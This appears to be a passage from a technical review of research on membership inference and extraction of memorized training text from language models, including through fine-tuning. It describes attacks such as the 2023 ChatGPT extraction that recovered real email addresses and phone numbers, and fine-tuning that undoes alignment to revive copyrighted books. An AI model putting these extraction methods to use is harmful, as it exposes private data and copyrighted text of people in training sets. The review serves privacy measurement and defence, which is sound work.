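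None of these experiments varied the length of fine-tuning relative to pretraining. The CIFAR-100 models were fine-tuned for 20 epochs and the Tiny ImageNet models for 40, in each case a fifth of the number of pretraining epochs. The best evidence on length comes from Xin and colleagues, who changed one setting at a time in their language encoders. Their attack became slightly less accurate with more epochs of fine-tuning on news articles, and less accurate with more fine-tuning data from Amazon reviews. It was most accurate, at 86%, when they updated only the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), compared with 82% when they updated the whole model.

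These small declines fit the idea that longer and broader fine-tuning weakens the trace. But the attack probably also detected the type of text, so the real membership signal could have fallen much faster than the attack's accuracy did.

### Direct attacks on language models

Developers usually train large language models on most of their pretraining data about once, far less often than in the image experiments, so any attack has much less to detect.

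Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five direct attacks, none of which trained shadow models, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Members and non-members came from the training and test splits of the Pile, the text collection the models were trained on. The strongest attack overall used a reference model and reached an AUC of 0.56 for the 12-billion-weight model on the Pile as a whole. No attack reached 0.6 on any individual source except GitHub code, where the highest AUC was 0.72.

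Duan and colleagues give several reasons for the poor results. With so much training data, a model overfits less to any one passage, and it sees most passages only about once. On other models trained for several epochs, the attacks' success rose linearly with the number of epochs. Passages outside the training data also share a lot of wording with it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article from the test split also appeared in the training split, as did 41.0% of those in a medical paper from PubMed Central.

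This shared wording makes it less clear what membership means. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly reworded passage may keep its sensitive information without matching the original string. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training passages, the attacks classified the altered passages as non-members with high confidence. A negative result for one exact wording therefore doesn't show that a model learned nothing from the passage.

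The attacks themselves might also have caused the poor results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. They pretrained more than 4,000 models on C4, a collection of web text. They trained each target on a random half of a fixed pool of texts, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. As standard, they used 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

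| Weights in the model | Pretraining data | Epochs | AUC of the direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Standard amount | 1 | 0.592 |
| 85 million | Standard amount | 1 | 0.699 |
| 302 million | Standard amount | 1 | 0.689 |
| 489 million | Standard amount | 1 | 0.547 |
| 1,018 million | Standard amount | 1 | 0.553 |
| 44 million | Standard amount | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Half the standard amount | 2 | 0.744 |
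| 140 million | About 1 million texts | 1 | 0.753 |
| 140 million | Standard amount | 10 | 0.797 |

The attack always did better than guessing, so pretraining leaves a detectable trace. But the AUC stayed below 0.7 whenever the model trained on the standard amount of data for one epoch. More shadow models would not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Extra epochs raised the AUC considerably, though the share of members found at very low false-positive rates hardly rose and sometimes fell.

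Even the most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members for a model with 140 million weights, Hayes and colleagues found that 287 were not members. Half the texts in the pool were members. If only 1% had been, about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been members.

LiRA's classification of a single text could also change when the model was retrained with the data in a different order, and for many members the chance of a correct classification was close to 50%. Members from the last part of training were easier to detect than earlier ones. This is consistent with the weaker results after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning adds more updates after every pretraining record, but the experiment didn't include fine-tuning.

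### What this means for an indirect test of a language model

A fine-tuned language model usually still predicts the next token, so an indirect tester can run the same attacks as on the base model. The tester doesn't need to work around missing labels, as they would with a classifier.

The newest benchmark, from *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), does this, although its main aim is to compare stages of training. The researchers tested OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, whose full training data is public. They used only the instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to follow requests, so their tests for pretraining data were indirect. They matched members and non-members for length and vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A blind baseline had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.5.

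The 14 attacks on pretraining data that needed no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.55, and the best averaged 0.61 across the four model sizes. The largest model was only slightly more exposed than the smallest, with averages of 0.57 and 0.54. Shi and colleagues did not run the same attacks on the OLMo 2 base models, so their results don't show how much of this exposure instruction tuning removed. They did test other developers' models trained on some of the same web text, and the average scores were within 0.03 of those for OLMo 2 models of similar size. But these models differ from OLMo 2 in too many ways for the comparison to replace a direct attack on the base models.

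Some data was far easier to detect. The base model's training ended with a stage of carefully selected data that included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The five best attacks detected these problems through the 32-billion-weight model with an average AUC of 0.97. However, the later training also used a version of GSM8K, so the same problems may have been in both datasets. The high score is therefore weak evidence of inherited leakage, but it shows that a low average for web pages is a poor guide to how detectable other kinds of text are.

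In the same study, Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the target model on known non-members and used the change in its scores to detect members. Combining this method with four attacks lowered each attack's average AUC by 0.01 to 0.08. Further fine-tuning can't create information about the pretraining data, and in these tests it didn't make the existing information easier to use.

If the direct signal is weak, an indirect test needs a large sample. Suppose a direct attack has an AUC of 0.70 and its scores for members and non-members follow two normal distributions of equal width. It would find about 0.9% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. If fine-tuning halved the distance between the distributions, the AUC would fall to 0.60 and the attack would find about 0.3%. With 1,000 members, it would correctly identify about three, compared with one by guessing, which is too small a difference to distinguish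 reliably from chance. With 10,000 members and as many non-members, it would correctly identify about 33 members, compared with 10 by guessing.

Overlap is also a bigger problem when the signal is this weak, because fine-tuning data is usually easier to detect. In *SOFT*, most attacks had an AUC above 0.8 for the fine-tuning data of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. If 10% of the supposed pretraining members were also in the fine-tuning data, and an attack detected those with an AUC of 0.9, the whole test would have an AUC of 0.54 even if the other 90% were undetectable. That is close to the average that Shi and colleagues found for pretraining data.

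A tester who has the base model can use the theoretical limit to catch such mistakes by running a direct attack on the same records. If the indirect attack does clearly better, the likely explanations are overlap, a difference between the two groups of texts, or a poor direct attack. Abascal and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.67 for Wikipedia passages through a fine-tuned Transformer-XL, higher than the best average for pretraining data in OLMo-Detect. The result could be genuine, because Transformer-XL had a small training set for its size, with less than one token per weight instead of 20. They had the public base model but reported no direct attack on it. Even a simple loss test on the same passages would have helped show whether 0.67 was plausible.

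## How much memorized text survives ordinary fine-tuning

Membership tests on large language models do poorly because most pretraining passages leave only a faint trace. A few leave a trace strong enough for the model to recite them word for word. In the experiments described here, models could still recite most of these passages after fine-tuning, and some text that had disappeared from a model's output later reappeared.

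### Counting the passages before and after

To measure survival, a tester follows a fixed set of passages through fine-tuning:

1. Take passages from the pretraining data and discard any that also appear in the fine-tuning data.
2. Give the base model the start of each passage and note which ones it continues word for word.
3. Discard passages that a model trained without them can also complete, such as a sequence of numbers.
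4. Fine-tune the base model.
5. Repeat the test with the same prompts and settings.

If M₀ is the set of passages that the base model completes and M₁ is the set that the fine-tuned model completes, then

survival rate = |M₀ ∩ M₁| / |M₀|.

Comparing only the two totals can understate the loss. If the base model completes 400 passages and the fine-tuned model completes 380, but only 350 of those are among the original 400, the total has fallen by 5% while the survival rate is 87.5%. Fine-tuning has also exposed 30 passages that the base model didn't complete.

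The result also depends on three settings, the first of which is the length of the prompt. Xiong and colleagues report that models complete more passages when they get more of the text. A longer prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations, so a passage that seems lost with a 20-token prompt might still appear with a 200-token one.

The second is the length of the required match. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's chance of getting each next token right from 99% to 97%. Its chance of reproducing 10 tokens in a row falls from 90% to 74%, but its chance of reproducing 50 falls from 61% to 22%, so the same change looks like a much larger loss on the 50-token test.

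The third is decoding. Suppose the base model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.52 and the runner-up 0.45, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.47 and 0.50. Greedy decoding now picks the wrong token every time, while random sampling still picks the right one 47% of the time. Repeated sampling also helps, since a model with a 22% chance of reproducing a passage in one attempt has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in ten.

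### How much Pythia 1B kept

Marek and colleagues counted the memorized passages that Pythia 1B could still complete after fine-tuning on either books or short dialogues with summaries. They tried four fine-tuning methods, with privacy settings that ranged from ε = 0.1 to no privacy guarantee. After full fine-tuning, LoRA or output-layer training, the model usually still completed more than 460 passages. After prefix tuning the count was often lower, and at ε = 0.1 it fell to about 430.

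These counts appear to come from a set of 505 passages that earlier researchers had found in the output of a larger model, Pythia 2.8B. Marek and colleagues also list the passages that Pythia 1B itself had memorized, but only 236 of them. If the counts do come from the set of 505, the model kept at least 91% of those passages under most methods and about 85% under prefix tuning at ε = 0.1.

Pythia 1B may not have been able to complete all 505 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may account for only part of the missing 9% and 15%. If it could complete 480, for example, the losses from fine-tuning would be about 4% and 10%.

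Most of the methods changed the model's other predictions little, which makes the high counts less surprising. Of the 236 passages that Pythia 1B had memorized, 192 came from GitHub code. Before fine-tuning, the model's average loss on GitHub code was 1.539. After fine-tuning on the dialogues with ε = 8, it was 1.541 with full fine-tuning, 1.544 with LoRA and 1.573 with output-layer training. With prefix tuning it rose to 1.768, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 20%. The lower count of memorized passages after prefix tuning may therefore be partly a side effect of the model becoming worse at predicting code in general.

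Prefix tuning also shows that a model can reproduce fewer memorized passages without losing any from its weights. Anyone who can remove the prefix gets back the original model with every memorized passage intact, so prefix tuning's value as protection depends on whether an attacker can remove it.

### Forgetting over a longer training run

Models forget some of what they memorize. Xiong and colleagues summarize several studies of this, including *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, and report that models tended to forget examples from early in training unless those examples appeared again. The suggested cause is parameter drift, in which later updates overwrite the changes that earlier examples made, so a long enough fine-tuning run should have the same effect.

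Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, examined a training run much longer than most fine-tuning. They compared Comma, an open English-language model, with DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens. Two-thirds of the additional training data was Danish text from the Dynaword collection. The rest came from Common Pile, the collection Comma was originally trained on.

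They gave both models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages from Common Pile, generated ten continuations of each, and searched the whole dataset for exact matches. They also tried everyday requests, requests related to the dataset's contents, and no prompt. The table shows how many outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens.

| Prompt | Comma | DFM Decoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens of a training passage | 1,358 | 1,139 | −16% |
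| Request related to the dataset | 210 | 139 | −34% |
| Everyday request | 94 | 59 | −37% |
| None | 1,767 | 194 | −89% |

Without a prompt, nearly all the matches disappeared, presumably because DFM Decoder now tends to write Danish. When given the start of a passage from Common Pile, it still produced long matches 84% as often as Comma did. Testing only without prompts would have made the model seem to have forgotten far more than it had.

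Even the 16% drop doesn't mean that exactly 16% of memorized passages were lost, because a match could come from anywhere in Common Pile. A stricter test required the output to reproduce the next 50 tokens of the same passage. Comma succeeded in 2.15% of attempts and DFM Decoder in 1.93%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Much of the matching text was also not private. Barmina and colleagues inspected 76 of Comma's outputs with long matches to prefix prompts and found code in 51 and licence text in 28.

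DFM Decoder's training had three stages of about 10 billion tokens each, all with the same data mixture. Barmina and colleagues ran the prefix test on the model after each stage.

| Model | Average longest match with Common Pile (tokens) | Outputs found whole in Common Pile | Average longest match with Dynaword (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 32.5 | 0.56% | – |
| DFM Decoder, stage 1 | 29.8 | 0.42% | 22.8 |
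| DFM Decoder, stage 2 | 30.2 | 0.47% | 24.1 |
| DFM Decoder, final | 30.2 | 0.37% | 25.4 |

The average match with Common Pile became shorter during the first stage. Twenty billion further tokens caused no clear additional forgetting, even though the model kept memorizing more of the Danish text.

This may be because the training data still included some of Common Pile, about 10 billion tokens, or around 2% of the original 464 billion. If the developers chose those tokens at random, the model saw few of the tested passages again, but similar English text and code may have been enough to keep its predictions stable. A training run on Danish alone would show how much the Common Pile text mattered.

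### Enron addresses in Llama-2

Fine-tuning for a narrow task doesn't reliably reduce recall either. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested Llama-2 models on the Enron emails, a public collection of more than 600,000 messages. They prompted each model with the 50, 100 or 200 tokens before an email address. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model produced that exact address.

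| Model | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, base | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned on mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned on programming | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 13 billion weights, base | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 13 billion, fine-tuned on mathematics | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| 13 billion, fine-tuned on programming | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

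Fine-tuning on mathematics cut the rate almost in half for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger one. Fine-tuning on programming raised the rate for the smaller model and had mixed effects on the larger one. Asante and colleagues conclude that task fine-tuning has no consistent effect on this kind of leakage.

Their results probably contain a labelling mistake, because the figures here for the two mathematics models at 200 tokens are the same as those for the two base models in a separate comparison with compressed models. The conclusion doesn't depend on which labels are right, because swapping them would still leave one model leaking more after fine-tuning and the other leaking less.

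More seriously, some of the correct answers may not be memorized. Meta doesn't disclose Llama-2's training data, so we can only assume that it includes the Enron emails. A model could also work out an address from a name in the message and the company's usual format. The totals don't show whether a fine-tuned model produced the same addresses as its base model.

Llama-2's chat versions almost never produced an exact address, although further fine-tuning can partly undo that kind of suppression.

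### Losing a fact and losing a passage

Other research on forgetting asks whether a model can still answer questions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the versions they had been trained from. They counted the multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and incorrectly afterwards. Some of the earlier answers would have been lucky guesses, so they subtracted the share of such changes that guessing would produce:

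F_chance = (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) · (1 − a₁).

Here a₀ and a₁ are the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and k is the number of options per question. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions is 70% both times, but only because 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 10% went from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%, of all questions going from right to wrong. Subtracting that from the 10% gives an adjusted figure for forgetting of 7%.

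Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less.

These figures can't be used to estimate how much memorized text survives. A fact may appear in thousands of documents in different words, and to pass the test a model only has to pick it out from a few options, but to recite a passage it has to produce every token in order. If fine-tuning made the model replace one word in a patient's record, the passage would count as lost even if the diagnosis was still there.

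A model can also fail a question without having lost the fact. Some models trained further on code answered ordinary questions and then went on to write code, which made the intended answer hard to identify. Harmon and colleagues caution that a newly wrong answer may mean only that the question no longer elicits the fact.

Random sampling can also make a model appear to forget. Harmon and colleagues sampled their models' answers rather than always taking the most probable token. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly would go from right to wrong between two runs 16% of the time, even with no training in between. The correction for guessing removes only a small part of this effect. The same problem affects tests of memorized passages, so a tester who uses sampling should run the base model twice and count the passages it reproduces the first time but not the second.

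### Forgotten addresses that come back

When a model stops outputting a passage, the passage may be gone from its weights, or the weights may still store it but the same prompts no longer elicit it. Personal information that disappears from the output and then returns is some evidence for the second explanation.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on it. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training run, gave each copy 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages, and searched the output for the addresses.

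The model forgot addresses throughout training. Some became extractable again after it trained on other text that shared word sequences with them, such as a person's name.

Borkar and colleagues also tested the effect of shared words directly, using 177 addresses that the model first produced after further training. They went back to the copy from before that training, removed all text containing the names in those addresses from the next portion of training data, and trained again. The retrained model produced only 10 of the addresses.

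More training on arbitrary text was less effective at making addresses extractable. When Borkar and colleagues replaced the later training data with fresh text, the four addresses they followed became extractable in an average of 36% of trials. Some of that text may have shared words with the addresses by chance.

These results suggest that the model kept some information from the first round of training that the original prompts didn't elicit. But an email address is much easier to reconstruct than a paragraph. If the later text mentions John Williams, a model that has learned a company's address format might produce the right address without having stored it. To tell recall from guessing, a tester could train a control model on the later text but never on the address.

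Some addresses may also have seemed to disappear because of how the test was done. A model that rarely produces an address could fail to produce it at one point in training and then produce it at the next, even if the weights had changed only slightly.

All the addresses were in the fine-tuning data, and Borkar and colleagues had checked that the base model didn't already produce them. They warn that ordinary fine-tuning could bring out personal information from pretraining in the same way. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, since they tracked addresses through a single fine-tuning run.

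### Which passages are most likely to survive

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported predictor of which passages a model can recite after fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without them. Barmina and colleagues found the same pattern before and after further training.

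| Copies in the training data | Passages tested | Comma | DFM Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2–9 | 36 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 or more | 26 | 48.5% | 45.0% |

The percentages are the share of attempts in which the model correctly produced the next 50 tokens. Passages with many copies were far easier to extract from both models. The success rate fell by about 7% for the most repeated passages and 11% for those with a single copy, but the test had too few repeated passages to establish whether they were harder to forget.

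Larger models memorize more text, so they have more to leak after fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forget fewer facts, so they plausibly retain more passages too. But when Asante and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llama-2 in the same way, the two models responded in opposite ways. None of these studies measured how much of a fixed set of passages survives fine-tuning across several model sizes.

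Short or narrow fine-tuning should preserve more memorized text, because it changes the model less. Marek and colleagues' results fit this, and so does a study of code models that Xiong and colleagues describe, in which text memorized during fine-tuning usually persisted through later training on human feedback. But DFM Decoder kept most of its recall through 30 billion tokens of training, mostly in another language, so a developer can't assume that a long fine-tuning run has removed memorized text. To measure the effect of length, a tester could fine-tune a model without the original data in the training mixture, save copies at several points, and run the same passages through each.

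## When fine-tuning brings back text the model had stopped reciting

The Llama-2 base models sometimes produced an exact Enron email address, but the chat versions almost never did. The chat versions had been through alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This training may have erased the addresses from the weights or only made the model less likely to output them. If the addresses are still in the weights, further fine-tuning could bring them back, even on data that doesn't contain them.

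### Gone from the weights or only from the output

To recite a passage, a model has to start it and then get every later token right. Suppose a base model, given a suitable prompt, starts a 50-token passage half the time and then gets each of the other 49 tokens right with 99% probability. It would recite the whole passage in about 31% of attempts.

Now suppose alignment training teaches the model to open with a refusal or a paraphrase, so that it starts the passage only once in a thousand attempts. If the later probabilities haven't changed, the success rate falls to about 0.06%, and a tester who makes 100 attempts will probably never see the passage. But the model still stores it, so any fine-tuning that gets the model to start the passage half the time, as it did before, will bring back the whole passage.

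If training had instead lowered the probability of each later token to 60%, the model would recite the passage less than once in a hundred billion attempts, even if it began the passage half the time. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would be very unlikely to restore all 49 of those probabilities. Real training usually changes both the opening and the later tokens, so a passage can be partly lost and partly held back.

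When a passage returns after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it, the wording may have come from the weights, from the prompt, or from the model producing a common phrase by chance. Only the first is inherited leakage, so a tester has to rule out the other two.

### Training text recovered from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and output training text at 150 times its usual rate. The attack required no prior knowledge of the training data. According to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different training examples for about $200.

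OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers checked ChatGPT's output against ten terabytes of public internet text. This method tends to undercount copied text because it misses any training text outside that collection. Schneier (2023), in *Extracting GPT's Training Data*, quotes their finding that over 5% of the output in the strongest version of the attack was copied word for word in runs of 50 tokens. Some outputs included a real email address and phone number.

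In their post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers warn that testing only the aligned model can hide vulnerabilities. OpenAI then blocked the attack, but the researchers objected that this did not address the memorized text, Security Affairs reports.

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, recovered thousands more training examples with two attacks that undo alignment. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes related experiments in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered parts of *New York Times* articles that came from the model's earlier training, not the fine-tuning data. They counted only extractions of at least 50 tokens. Cooper is a co-author of both extraction papers.

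ChatGPT had therefore kept at least some of this text through alignment training. The experiments can't show how much of its memorized text alignment had hidden, because outsiders can't access the base model to compare the two.

### Training on one author and recalling others

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested recall on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of the books, the models had been fine-tuned on other books by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they had been fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

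The main measure was coverage. For each passage of 300 to 500 words, Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs and looked for runs of five or more consecutive words that also appeared anywhere in the book. They removed any part of a run that repeated five or more words from the prompt, and kept what was left if it was still at least five words long. Then they marked every word of the book that fell within a remaining run:

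coverage = marked words / all words in the book.

A 60,000-word book with 30,000 marked words has 50% coverage. The marked words could be one unbroken half of the book or 6,000 separate five-word phrases.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage, and its longest exact run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.2% on books by the author they had trained on, and 48.5% on other authors' books when they had trained on Murakami's novels. The two groups contained different books, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Murakami's novels were better training data. Coverage was higher for popular books (the rank correlation between average coverage and number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70), and the second group included bestsellers such as *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. When Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors in five further tests,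 the results were nearly the same.

They also fine-tuned one version of the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and another on machine-generated short stories, then tested both on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Woolf's novels brought back about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami's did. The machine-generated stories had a much weaker effect. The figures for them in this table are those Cooper gives from the paper's first version.

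| Recall of *The Handmaid's Tale* | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage after training on Murakami | 72.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% |
| Coverage after training on synthetic stories | 19.4% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Longest exact run after Murakami (words) | 425 | 326 | 244 |
| Longest exact run after synthetic stories (words) | 18 | 64 | 90 |
| Runs of more than 20 words after Murakami | 551 | 589 | 142 |
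| Runs of more than 20 words after synthetic stories | 0 | 26 | 11 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning revives memorized text when the fine-tuning data was itself part of pretraining, as Woolf's novels almost certainly were. But Woolf's novels, unlike the synthetic stories, are also literary prose by a human author. Fine-tuning on novels published after the models' pretraining would show which difference matters. Developers need that result to know whether fine-tuning on their company's own unpublished documents carries the same risk.

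The developers don't disclose their pretraining data, so the evidence that it included these books is circumstantial. Liu and colleagues found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. They then searched two large web collections for the longest runs from each book and found no exact match for 61% of these runs. They suggest that the models trained on complete copies of the books, not just on excerpts posted online. But the share without a match fell to 26% when they ignored capitals and punctuation. One of the runs they still list as missing was on a website in one of the web collections, where formatting broke up the text. Web copies could therefore explain more of the recall than the exact-match search indicates.

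### One model at three stages

Llama-3.1-405B allows a more direct test of whether alignment erases text, because Meta released both the base model and the instruction-trained version. Liu and colleagues measured coverage of the same books at each stage.

| Stage | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

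The base model's longest run of recited text was 2,680 words. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought back much of the coverage that the instruction-trained version had lost. Those novels could not have taught the model the text of other authors' books, so testing only the instruction-trained version would have wrongly suggested that the model remembered little of them. The same pattern appeared with two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

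The highest score after fine-tuning was still below the base model's, which is consistent with the limit on indirect attacks. The gap doesn't measure how much text instruction training had erased, since different fine-tuning might have recovered more. The stages are also hard to compare exactly, because a base model continues text while an instruction-trained model carries out requests, and one prompt may not suit both equally well.

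### Cooper's objections

Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can surface memorized text, and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of such text in leading models. Cooper also accepts the long exact runs as real extraction, but disputes the coverage and the headline claim that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

Cooper first objects that a match of five words is too short to attribute to memorization. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase such as "he looked at her and" could appear in almost any novel. The software that measures coverage even counts "don't" as two words.

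Pooling the matches makes this worse. A book of 300 passages leads to 30,000 outputs, which together are about 100 times the length of the book. If a phrase appears in just one output, every occurrence of that phrase in the book counts as covered. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage between 20% and 51% but no run of more than 20 words from the passage that the prompt described.

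The full results for GPT-4o after training on Murakami show how poorly coverage can track exact recall.

| Book | Coverage | Longest exact run (words) | Runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 69.2% | 444 | 1,256 |
| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
| *Midnight's Children* | 22.6% | 103 | 36 |

*The Client* has twice the coverage of *Midnight's Children*, but only *Midnight's Children* has long runs. Plain, conventional prose may be easier to match five words at a time. That possibility also weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that the three models must have trained on much of the same text because their coverage scores rise and fall together from book to book. A book full of common phrases would score high with every model.

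Cooper's second objection is that the summaries can leak the book's wording. Each summary is about half as long as the passage and keeps its names and the order of events. Suppose a summary includes Ana leaving her keys with the porter. If the book's sentence is "Ana left the keys with the porter", a model could write the same seven words without having seen the book. The trimming step wouldn't catch this, because the summary and the book share only four consecutive words. Cooper adds that the released code gave GPT-4o extra instructions to follow the summary closely that the other two models apparently didn't get, so the three models' scores are not strictly comparable.

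A tester could measure both problems with a negative control, by running the whole procedure on books published after the model was trained. Any coverage of those books must be a false positive. Liu and colleagues' experiment with synthetic stories can't replace this control, because it changes the fine-tuning data but still tests a book the model had probably seen.

That experiment's result is also a problem for the coverage measure. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4% after training on synthetic stories, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. The paper's first version described this condition as near-zero extraction. Cooper replies that 19.4% can't be treated as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

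Cooper also rejects the suggestion that the outputs could substitute for buying the book. The matching pieces are scattered among other text, and a user would need the book to write the summaries, pick out the matches and put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 per book.

### What the revised paper answers

Liu and colleagues' later revision of the paper doesn't cite Cooper's critique, but it includes some of the missing evidence, such as the share of coverage that comes from runs of each length. Multiplying each share by the average coverage shows roughly how much of a book is covered by runs of that length.

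| Length of run (words) | Share of covered words, other authors | Approximate share of book | Share of covered words, same author | Approximate share of book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 76.6% | 37% | 89.8% | 32% |
| 10–19 | 11.7% | 6% | 6.7% | 2% |
| 20–49 | 6.1% | 3% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 50 or more | 5.6% | 3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Cooper's threshold of about 37 words falls within the 20–49 band. By that standard, the models recalled between 3% and 6% of an average book by another author, and about 1% of an average book by the author they were trained on. Both figures are far below the headline coverage.

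Some books were far above average. With GPT-4o, runs of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. With Gemini, they covered 41.6% of *Sapiens*. These books raise the average, so the share for a typical book is probably well below 3%.

In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues also estimate how much coverage arises by chance. On average, 0.9% of a book matched another, unrelated book, and 11.1% matched the outputs that fine-tuned models had generated for an unrelated book. The latter is higher than GPT-4o's 7.4% before fine-tuning, so some of the apparent gain may reflect only a change in writing style.

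Chance matches alone can't explain an average of 48.5%. If chance would mark a share c of the words anyway, and other causes independently mark a share m, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − c).

With c = 11.1%, an observed coverage of 48.5% gives m = 42%. Using the 19.4% from the synthetic-story experiment as c instead gives m = 36%. But m still includes any wording the model pieced together from the summary, so it is not a measure of memorization. The chance test doesn't correct for that wording because its outputs came from summaries of a different book.

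Liu and colleagues tested separately for leakage from the prompt by checking, over 73,170 combinations of passage and model, whether recall was greater when the summary shared more words, names or meaning with the original passage. The correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09, so no measure accounted for even 1% of the variation in recall. However, they measured recall by the longest match for each passage, not by coverage. The result is good evidence that summaries don't explain the long runs, but much weaker evidence about the five-to-nine-word runs that make up most of the coverage. Cooper had never claimed that summaries explain the long runs.

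Other results in the paper also suggest that the longer runs did not come from leakage. In 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's, the fine-tuned model recited a different passage from the one the summary described. A summary of one passage is very unlikely to supply the exact wording of another. The recited passage tended to be similar in meaning to the summary, which suggests that a prompt on a related subject can be enough to bring back memorized text.

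None of these controls uses a book that the models can't have seen. Nobody can say how much of the short-run coverage is memorization until someone runs the full procedure on such books, including summaries of their own passages.

### How much of each claim holds

The evidence supports Liu and colleagues' central finding that fine-tuning on one author's novels made three models from different companies recite long passages by other authors. Neither chance nor the prompt plausibly explains an exact run of 400 words. High coverage alone doesn't establish their broader claim that the models can reproduce most of a book. That claim has good support for *Coraline* but not for the typical book in their sample.

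Cooper's criticism of the coverage measure also holds, because the revised paper's own figures show that more than three-quarters of the covered words lie in runs of fewer than ten words. But Cooper's description of a covered book as a scattered patchwork is too strong for *Coraline*, where long runs make up most of the text. Even then, as Cooper points out, the method requires a copy of the book, so the experiment is better evidence of what the weights store than of what a stranger could obtain. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT is more relevant to what a stranger could obtain, because it worked without any knowledge of the training text.

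A tester could find out what an aligned model still stores by fine-tuning a copy on unrelated text and then looking for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The prompts should contain as little of the original wording as possible, and the test set should include documents written after the model's training. A tester shouldn't expect private records to come back as readily as bestsellers, because popular books appear on the web in many copies, while a clinic's letter or a forum post may have appeared in the pretraining data only once. Liu and colleagues tested only published books, so their results don't show how often fine-tuning brings back letters or posts like these.

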